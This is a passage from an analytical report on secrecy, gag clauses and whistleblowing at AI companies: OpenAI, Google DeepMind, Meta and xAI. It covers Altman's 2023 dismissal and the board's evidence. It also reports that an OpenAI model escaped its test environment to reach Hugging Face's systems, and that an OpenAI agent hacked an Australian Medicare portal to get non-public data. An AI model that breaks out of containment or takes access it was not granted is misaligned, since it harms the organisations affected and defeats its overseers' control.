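Few people would accept that trade, and a colleague with the same worries but a mortgage or a sick child could reasonably have signed. Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how many other employees shared his concerns. It left him free to describe the agreement in public, while anyone who had signed risked losing their equity by doing so.

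OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, so Kokotajlo did not have to give up the money. But he could not have known this when he decided, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law offered him little protection.

### The signatures, and what OpenAI withdrew

On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, called it embarrassing and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have known.

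Four days later Piper published a second article, based on company documents with executives' signatures. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the head of personnel, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the founding documents of the holding company that managed employees' equity in April 2023. Those documents gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' units or keep them from selling.

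OpenAI's power to block sales of employees' units mattered almost as much as its power to cancel them. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange and generally had to wait for sales that the company organized. A former employee whom OpenAI excluded from those sales could be unable to sell units worth a fortune on paper.

Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to learn about the provision, but not that he read it. Chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and the holding company's papers covered much else. The letter to departing staff was harder to overlook because it stated the condition plainly, but Altman had not signed it. Kwon told Vox that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for the delay. The question of what Altman knew was sensitive at OpenAI, whose board had briefly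 removed him six months earlier after accusing him of a lack of candour.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the promise was mutual, and said it was removing the clause from its standard departure papers. Former employees still had to keep confidential information private, so those who were now free to criticise OpenAI might still hesitate to publish the test results behind their criticism.

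Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat could still have had an effect. If everyone who feared losing the money signed and kept quiet, the company would never have had to carry out the threat.

### The letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC, asking it to investigate the company's agreements. They said that OpenAI had required staff to sign illegally restrictive contracts to obtain employment, severance and other payments, and that the SEC already had copies.

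The SEC has a rule against impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI had broken the rule in four ways:

- Its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
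- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to encourage and support whistleblowers.

The consent requirement was potentially the most damaging of these. Under the contract, an employee who believed that OpenAI was misleading its investors would have had to ask the company for permission before giving the SEC a confidential document. Asking would have revealed who was about to report the company and for what. An employee who went ahead without asking would have risked a claim for breach of contract and, under the waiver, would have had no reward to help pay the legal bills.

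After The Washington Post published the allegations, OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said that the company's whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Even if both statements are true, they don't address the complaint, which was largely about contracts people had signed earlier. An employee who reads a contract requiring consent may not know that a separate policy overrides it.

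The whistleblowers' lawyers had anticipated the point about reform, noting that the SEC had penalized another company over such wording even though that company agreed to change it. They wanted the SEC to make sure OpenAI had corrected all of its old agreements. As far as is publicly known, the SEC has not brought a case against OpenAI over these agreements, so the claim that they were illegal remains an allegation. But the SEC often keeps its inquiries confidential, so the lack of a public case does not clear OpenAI.

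### Warnings about risks that break no law

A right to contact the SEC would not have helped every worried employee. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking publicly about the dangers they saw. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

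Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with a later incident. In 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body, because the employee would have been describing a danger and might not have been able to name any law that OpenAI was breaking.

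In the Theranos case, Erika Cheung could complain to a regulator whose job was to check whether laboratories tested blood accurately. An AI researcher who thinks a company is training a dangerous model too quickly may have no equivalent agency to call. Public criticism may be the researcher's only way to get an outsider to act, and a non-disparagement clause forbids it.

The signers asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbade criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested benefits. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as trade secrets were protected. They would not retaliate against people who shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

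The last commitment is the most contentious. An employee may misjudge a risk, and publishing the details of a model's weakness could help criminals as well as competitors. The signers partly accepted this, saying that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. That leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate, and a company and its critics would probably disagree.

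OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline whose reports go to management would not have satisfied the signers, for much the same reason that a duty to report misconduct to Holmes and Balwani was of little use at Theranos.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two Google DeepMind researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work. Their resignations prompted colleagues in Britain to check their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The colleagues found that they too had promised not to disparage the company, even after leaving.

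The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. Citing that report, Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many of the staff had to sign the clause to get the job. Dozens joined a discussion group about it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued that the technology was so important and changing so fast that the public could often learn of its harms only if insiders spoke out.

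Staff petitioned their managers to remove the clause from their contracts. Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people after they left, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It has begun leaving the restriction out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. New hires will therefore be free to criticize Google after leaving, but longtime researchers, who probably know more, have only the company's word that it will not sue them.

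Sofia Liguori was probably one of the two researchers who resigned. She had joined Google DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) recounts that she objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. Google says this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence.

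Liguori first tried to raise the matter inside the company. She wrote to her immediate colleagues and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. In April 2026 more than 600 employees petitioned Google's chief executive not to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, but Google signed the contract. Liguori officially resigned on 20 October and began to speak publicly despite the clause.

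Most of what Liguori objected to was already in newspapers, so an NDA would have had little to protect, but the non-disparagement clause could still apply. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be dismissed, but that "being sued by Google is different". In the first week of November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticized Google after leaving.

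Staff and outside commentators doubt that a court would enforce the clause. One employee told the Post that if it was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The clause may also have survived through inertia, since large companies reuse contract templates for years without reconsidering each clause, but that does not explain why Google would keep it in existing contracts after promising not to use it. Google could release its employees by sending them a message, as OpenAI did with its former employees.

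### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company can say it does not enforce such clauses and later try to enforce one, as Sarah Wynn-Williams accuses Meta of doing. She joined Facebook in 2011, became its director of global public policy and was fired in August 2017. She did not develop AI, and her memoir, *Careless People*, is about Facebook's leadership in the 2010s. Her case is relevant because Meta, which develops AI models, has pursued her under the kind of clause that OpenAI and Google say they will not use.

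Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement after her dismissal. According to *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), it forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and its officers. It allowed good-faith opinions she offered in future jobs, as long as they were not disparaging. Another clause sent disputes to arbitration, a private process in which someone appointed by the parties or an arbitration body decides the case instead of a judge. Meta also promised not to disparage her.

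Meta says Wynn-Williams accepted arbitration when she took a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges that she signed under duress. She says Meta would let her claim the more than $300,000 in business expenses she had paid herself, and keep health insurance for herself and two young children, only if she signed, and that it never repaid the expenses. If she is right about the expenses, part of what Meta offered was money it already owed her, much as OpenAI's staff had already earned their equity. The payout makes duress harder to argue but does not rule it out.

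*Careless People* accuses Meta's executives of sexual harassment, seeking favour with the Chinese government and targeting advertisements at emotionally vulnerable teenage girls. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the book a mix of old, previously reported claims and "false accusations about our executives", the NZ Herald reported. He said Meta had fired the book's author, Sarah Wynn-Williams, for poor performance and toxic behaviour. She says it fired her as she was preparing to give evidence of harassment to its human resources department.

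On 6 March 2025, five days before publication, Meta wrote to her publisher threatening a defamation claim. The next day it instead began an emergency arbitration under the severance agreement. This made the case much simpler for Meta, because truth is a defence to defamation and a lawsuit would have had to deal with whether her statements were false. To enforce the non-disparagement clause, Meta could argue that she had broken her promise not to make critical comments, whether or not they were true.

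The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled on 12 March. Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing the day before, and says Meta had notified her only at an old email address that it knew she no longer used. Her motion lists what the order requires of her:

- She must not make disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments about Meta.
- She must not promote the book, on a tour "or otherwise".
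- She must not publish or distribute it further, as far as that is in her control.
- She must not repeat her earlier critical comments, and must retract them.

The order did not bind the publisher, Macmillan, which had not signed the severance agreement. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order did not refer to the claims in the book. Macmillan kept selling the memoir, which reached number one on the New York Times bestseller list, probably helped by the publicity around Meta's attempt to stop it.

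Gowen found that Meta had established a "likelihood of success" on its contract claim, KQED reported. The finding was preliminary, made without hearing her side, and the full case was to go to a different arbitrator. Meta overstated the decision when it later said that an arbitrator "already ruled" that the book broke her agreement, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (2026).

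The order allowed Wynn-Williams to file claims with government agencies that enforce the law. She had already complained to the SEC in April 2024, and she went to the Justice Department in March 2025. Legislators, however, do not enforce laws. When she asked Gowen to lift the order, he suggested that she could not talk informally with them because they might repeat her allegations publicly. She still testified at a Senate hearing on 9 April 2025.

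By 2026 the dispute was largely about what counted as promoting the book. In March Meta asked the new arbitrator to penalize her for several public appearances, at $1,500 per alleged violation plus legal fees and any income from the events. She says she spoke only about subjects such as internet regulation and AI in warfare, and had told the organizers beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or the book. The arbitrator warned her that she would breach the order if she chose to appear at any event where she should know that the book would be on sale and that her presence would probably encourage sales.

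She therefore asked the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, not to sell the book in connection with her appearance there in May, and she sat on the panel without speaking. Meta asked for further penalties, citing press reports that book sales had risen after the event. On this reading, an author could breach the order without speaking if her appearance drew enough attention. Meta has a reasonable interest in stopping her from evading the order through other people, but it is hard to see how she could have complied more fully without giving up public events.

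Meta's main claim is the larger threat. It seeks $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, so 16 breaches would cost her $800,000, more than the payout Meta says she received. Meta also wants other damages and her earnings from book sales that resulted from the alleged breaches.

### Meta's earlier promises and the pending case

Wynn-Williams argues that Meta had publicly given up the rights it is now using. In 2018 it said it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims. In 2022 it told shareholders that it did not enforce non-disparagement clauses that prevented discussion of unlawful conduct at work. She says she relied on both statements when she decided to speak.

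At one point in her motion, she describes the second promise as covering non-disparagement clauses "in any circumstances", but the statement she goes on to describe is narrower. The narrower promise would help her with the chapters on harassment, but less with her account of Zuckerberg's dealings with China, unless those dealings also count as unlawful conduct at work. A former Google employee might face a similar argument over exactly what an executive promised in November 2026.

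On 25 June 2026 she sued Meta in federal court in California. She wants the judge to cancel the order as a violation of her freedom of speech and to stop the arbitration. She relies partly on a 2022 federal law that lets people with sexual harassment disputes refuse arbitration they had agreed to in advance. That argument depends largely on whether the judge sees this as a dispute about harassment, which the book describes, or about a contract forbidding criticism, which is how Meta presented it to the arbitrator. She also notes that the National Labor Relations Board invalidated a less restrictive clause in another Meta separation agreement in 2024.

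Meta replied that Wynn-Williams was using the legal process to sell books and called her memoir "divorced from reality", ABC News reported. Lawyers for both sides argued before the judge in August. The full arbitration hearing was then due in October, but in late November she was still writing about life under the order. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes her essay in The Guardian, where she says she rehearses sentences before speaking and worries about which word will bring the next legal letter. Her case is unresolved, and neither the truth of the memoir nor the validity of the severance agreement has had a full hearing.

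### Two disputed dismissals

Even employees who have signed no unusual contract may fear being fired for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the discrimination allegation.

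The timing is somewhat suspicious, but it fits either account. An executive can raise a serious safety concern and also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a real complaint as a pretext for removing someone inconvenient. It would help to know who made the discrimination complaint, whether they made it before she objected to the launch, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger legal protection, concede that almost nobody can prove the firing was retaliation. They worry that the fired executive's former colleagues will draw their own conclusions anyway.

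In June 2026 a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued it in a California state court. He claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The complaint gives only his side, so it is not evidence that xAI fired him for that reason. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand the company's internal messages about the dismissal, and xAI can produce any evidence that it had other grounds. But employment cases often settle before then, and companies commonly ask for confidentiality in return.

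## OpenAI: what its board and outside authorities were told

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, it agreed to take him back. Since then, several former colleagues have testified about his conduct, a law firm has reviewed the dismissal, and Altman has defended himself in court, so outsiders know more about this dispute than about any similar one at an AI company. No court has found that he misled the board, and he denies being dishonest.

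In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September. The company admits it should have told them sooner.

### The power to dismiss Altman

A charity controlled OpenAI's business. In its announcement of the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the charity's board "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors could therefore replace the chief executive of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote. The independent directors held no equity, so they had no money at stake.

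The board then had six members. Three of them ran the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who headed the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors made a majority, so they had the legal power to remove the chief executive, unlike the Theranos board, which could not outvote Elizabeth Holmes because she was the controlling shareholder.

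The directors who removed Altman had only recently gained the votes to do so. In an October 2025 deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said it was not feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The announcement said that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering [the board's] ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no example. The accusation covers more than lying, since an executive can also mislead directors by leaving out something they would obviously want to know.

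### ChatGPT

Toner gave the first detailed public account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that nobody told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the directors learned of it on Twitter.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, replied in The Economist. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and built it on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

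Taylor and Summers did not deny that the directors had received no notice of ChatGPT's release. They explained why management might have thought notice was unnecessary, and their explanation is fairly convincing. Few people at OpenAI expected the product to reach 100 million monthly users within three months, the figure given in AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman*. Altman could hardly have been hiding a product that anyone with an internet connection could try. The episode is better evidence that he didn't think he needed to consult the board.

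### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Despite its name, Altman owned it. Toner said he had not told the board that he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that a director first heard something odd about the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and that the board took months to find out who owned it.

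OpenAI says the arrangement was temporary, that it allowed the company to set up the fund quickly, and that Altman made no money from it. A regulatory filing in spring 2024 showed that he no longer controlled the fund.

Altman's ownership of the fund is therefore documented, and the dispute is over whether he told the board and whether it mattered. OpenAI's answer deals mostly with whether he profited. Someone can legally own a fund without earning anything from it, but directors have no reason to check if they don't know about the ownership. He had a stronger reason to tell them about the fund than about ChatGPT, because boards are supposed to look for conflicts of interest and can't rely on the person who may have one to decide that it is harmless.

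The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit revealed more about Altman's finances. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reported that documents detailed his investments in companies working alongside OpenAI. These investments raised questions about conflicts of interest, but they are not evidence that he hid them from the directors.

### Safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint committee, the deployment safety board, that reviewed models before release. Toner said that on multiple occasions Altman gave directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had. The directors did not attend the reviews, so they would have had trouble noticing the errors.

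In one case described in Hagey's article, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, the independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test at the meeting.

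If the account of the three additions is right, Toner asked for the records behind an executive's answer, which the venture fund investigating nate had failed to do. But the account does not show whether Altman lied. He may have misremembered, or relied on a colleague who had told him all three were approved.

Sutskever made a related accusation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, in a memo to the independent directors. He wrote that Altman had misrepresented the executive Jason Kwon's view of the safety board to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. By Hagey's account, Altman told Murati that the legal department considered a review unnecessary, but when she checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied having said so.

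Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had never asked Kwon about this. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. The alleged lie was to Murati, so it bears directly on Altman's honesty with executives and only indirectly on his candour with directors.

When Toner's podcast interview came out, Taylor replied that, according to the law firm's review, concerns about product safety had not been the basis for Altman's dismissal. This does not fully answer Toner's complaint, because a director who is satisfied that a model is safe can still object to being told that it passed a review it never had.

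### Where the board's evidence came from

On the first page of his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that the independent directors had asked for supporting screenshots, and that most or all of those he included came from Murati. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), a Reuters report from the trial, adds that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

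He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in an email that disappeared after being read. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He also worried about leaks.

This precaution meant that Altman could not correct any mistakes in the memo, much of which was second-hand. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, apparently after hearing it from the executive Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it or speak to Diane Yoon, then head of personnel, about meetings she had attended. He said it had not occurred to him. He suggested people the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether they had interviewed them.

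The fifty-two pages of screenshots came mostly from one executive, Murati, so they provided less corroboration than their length suggested. They could still be accurate. Murati had witnessed many of the conversations directly, and she had criticized Altman's leadership well before the crisis, in a 2022 memo that jurors saw at the trial. But by Sutskever's account, her working relationship with Altman had gone badly, and the directors also needed someone else's version.

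Sutskever later said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He said the removal process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. But he did not withdraw his accusations, and he had little financial reason to repeat them. The Miami Herald reported that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

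### Four days

Brockman quit the day Altman was dismissed. By that evening three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned.

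The directors kept their full legal authority throughout. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, who could leave within a week and continue the same work at Microsoft. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if most of the staff left. Investors had no vote, but they could offer or withhold jobs, money and computing power.

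Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Sutskever testified he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he had come to believe Altman was honest.

By Sutskever's account, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that letting it be destroyed would go against its mission. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her reading of the charity's purpose is defensible, since the charity exists to benefit humanity and has no duty to keep a company alive, but her reply was very unlikely to win over the company's staff. The directors also talked that weekend with Anthropic, a rival developer, about a merger that would have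 put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The talks were very brief, and Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

During this time, the board never explained publicly what Altman had failed to tell it. Employees had to weigh a chief executive they knew against a one-sentence accusation from directors most of them had probably never met. Bloomberg reported that even Emmett Shear, the board's second interim chief executive, planned to leave unless the board gave him written evidence to support its reasons for firing Altman.

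The directors had some reasons for keeping quiet. Toner later said they gave almost no warning of the dismissal because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it. According to Hagey, they also felt unable to reveal that Murati had provided evidence. Publicly accusing someone of lying can also invite a defamation suit. But because the board shared the evidence with only a handful of people, it had almost no allies once the news was out. Staff did not know that Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied much of the case against Altman, and she herself joined the call for his return.

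Explaining more might not have saved the decision. Employees would still have had their shares to consider, and Altman's supporters would have quickly found the second-hand passages in the memo. But a fuller explanation would at least have given employees something to judge, because the examples about the Startup Fund and the three GPT-4 additions were specific enough to check.

### The WilmerHale review

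Three weeks after the dismissal, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the decision. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. They examined the management problems that people had reported to the old board and some that the lawyers found themselves. In March 2024 OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings, which is a few paragraphs long.

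WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also criticized the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

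The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal is compatible with quite serious failures of candour, because boards have wide freedom to keep or dismiss a chief executive and very little conduct obliges them to do either. Altman's supporters often treat the finding as an acquittal. There is an argument for that reading, since one would expect lawyers with 30,000 documents to say that a chief executive had to go if they found that he had repeatedly lied to his directors.

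WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. So WilmerHale accepted that the directors sincerely believed this and were not hiding another motive. The committee published no conclusion about whether the directors were right, or about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or the safety reviews.

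OpenAI has not published a full report. Companies often keep such reviews private because publishing them can mean giving up the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published. But the committee could have released specific findings without naming witnesses. Its summary mentions several briefings from WilmerHale but no written report. Taylor and Summers, who ran the committee, were reviewing the agreement to rehire Altman, which had also put them on the board, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

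The board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, added three directors and created an anonymous hotline. OpenAI later cited the hotline in its reply to employees who wanted a right to warn the public.

### What the Musk trial settled

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyers went over Altman's 2023 dismissal at length to argue that OpenAI's own directors had not trusted him, although his candour with the board was not one of the claims.

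In video testimony, Toner said the board dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, citing "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley also testified about the dismissal, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed both women among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who questioned Altman's honesty, according to Invezz. Altman rejected that description under cross-examination, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

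Eight witnesses are a lot, but Musk's side chose which testimony to emphasize, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. Some of the eight may also have been repeating one another's accounts, as Sutskever's memo repeated Murati's.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*. The jury therefore never had to decide which witnesses to believe about Altman. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* said the verdict left the allegations of manipulation against him largely unresolved. The trial was useful mainly because the accusers testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them.

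### The Medicare portal

The dates in the Australian case require much less guesswork because the government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these records. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

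| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach |
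| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. It found the breach while rechecking billions of old training and evaluation runs, which it began doing after its model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Nobody has produced evidence that the company knew about it before August.

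In the email, OpenAI called the breach a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said that, at that stage, nobody was believed to have accessed personal information.

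### Two explanations for the delay

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated this to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

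OpenAI volunteered a broadly accurate account of the breach to an agency that had noticed nothing, which is strong evidence that it did not mean to hide the breach for good. Joseph Sullivan's team at Uber, by contrast, had paid for silence. But OpenAI's explanation for the four-week delay is weak. Its email was only five paragraphs long, and it is unclear which of those facts took a month to establish. Once OpenAI found that it had broken into a government server, it could have said so in one sentence and sent the details later.

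The choice of address is also hard to defend, because OpenAI had access to the most senior people in the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing reports in The Guardian, notes that Altman met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

It is not known whether Altman had heard about it by then. If he had, he left out something Marles would have wanted to know, which is close to what Toner accused him of doing to the board. If he had not, nobody had told the chief executive about a break-in at a foreign government's health portal before he met that government's acting leader, even though OpenAI's security team had documented it weeks earlier. He could have cleared this up at the October hearing, but he did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite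 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

The Australian government added to the delay, but only after OpenAI had taken four weeks to send the email. Services Australia waited 12 days after receiving it to ask OpenAI for details, although the company had offered a briefing. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to, so both sides had an interest in controlling when the public found out.

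Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In October the government was still considering whether the hack had broken Australian law. It was also considering a rule requiring companies to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was still searching its old records for more.

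## What the cases share and what research on fraud and silence adds

The table below compares these cases because the companies used many of the same tools and sometimes gave the same reasons. A company's inclusion does not imply wrongdoing. Only the Theranos and Uber cases have ended in convictions, and the dispute at Google DeepMind does not involve a particular hidden fact.

| Case | What was hidden, and from whom | Means | Reason given | Who brought it out | How long it took | Was wrongdoing proved? |
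| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theranos | From investors and Walgreens: most tests ran on other companies' machines | Divided teams, NDAs, threats of lawsuits, staged demonstrations | Siemens could copy the modifications | Three former employees, a reporter, inspectors | About two years from the Walgreens launch | Yes, fraud on investors |
| Uber | From the FTC and the public: a breach affecting 57 million people | An NDA containing a false statement; news confined to a small group | The payment was a bug bounty | Investigators for the board, then a new chief executive | One year | Yes, obstruction and misprision |
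| nate | From investors and most staff: an automation rate near zero | Restricted dashboard, orders to keep quiet | The rate was a trade secret | People with inside knowledge, through The Information | Just over two years | No; alleged and denied |
| OpenAI's exit agreement | From the public: former staff had promised not to criticize the company | NDA, non-disparagement clause, threat to equity | None; Altman said he had not known of the equity provision | Vox, using company documents | At least a year | No; illegality alleged to the SEC |
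| OpenAI's board | From directors: Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund and, allegedly, facts about safety reviews | Omission and, allegedly, false statements | The fund arrangement was temporary and earned him nothing | Directors, with evidence from two executives | Months or longer | No; Altman denies dishonesty |
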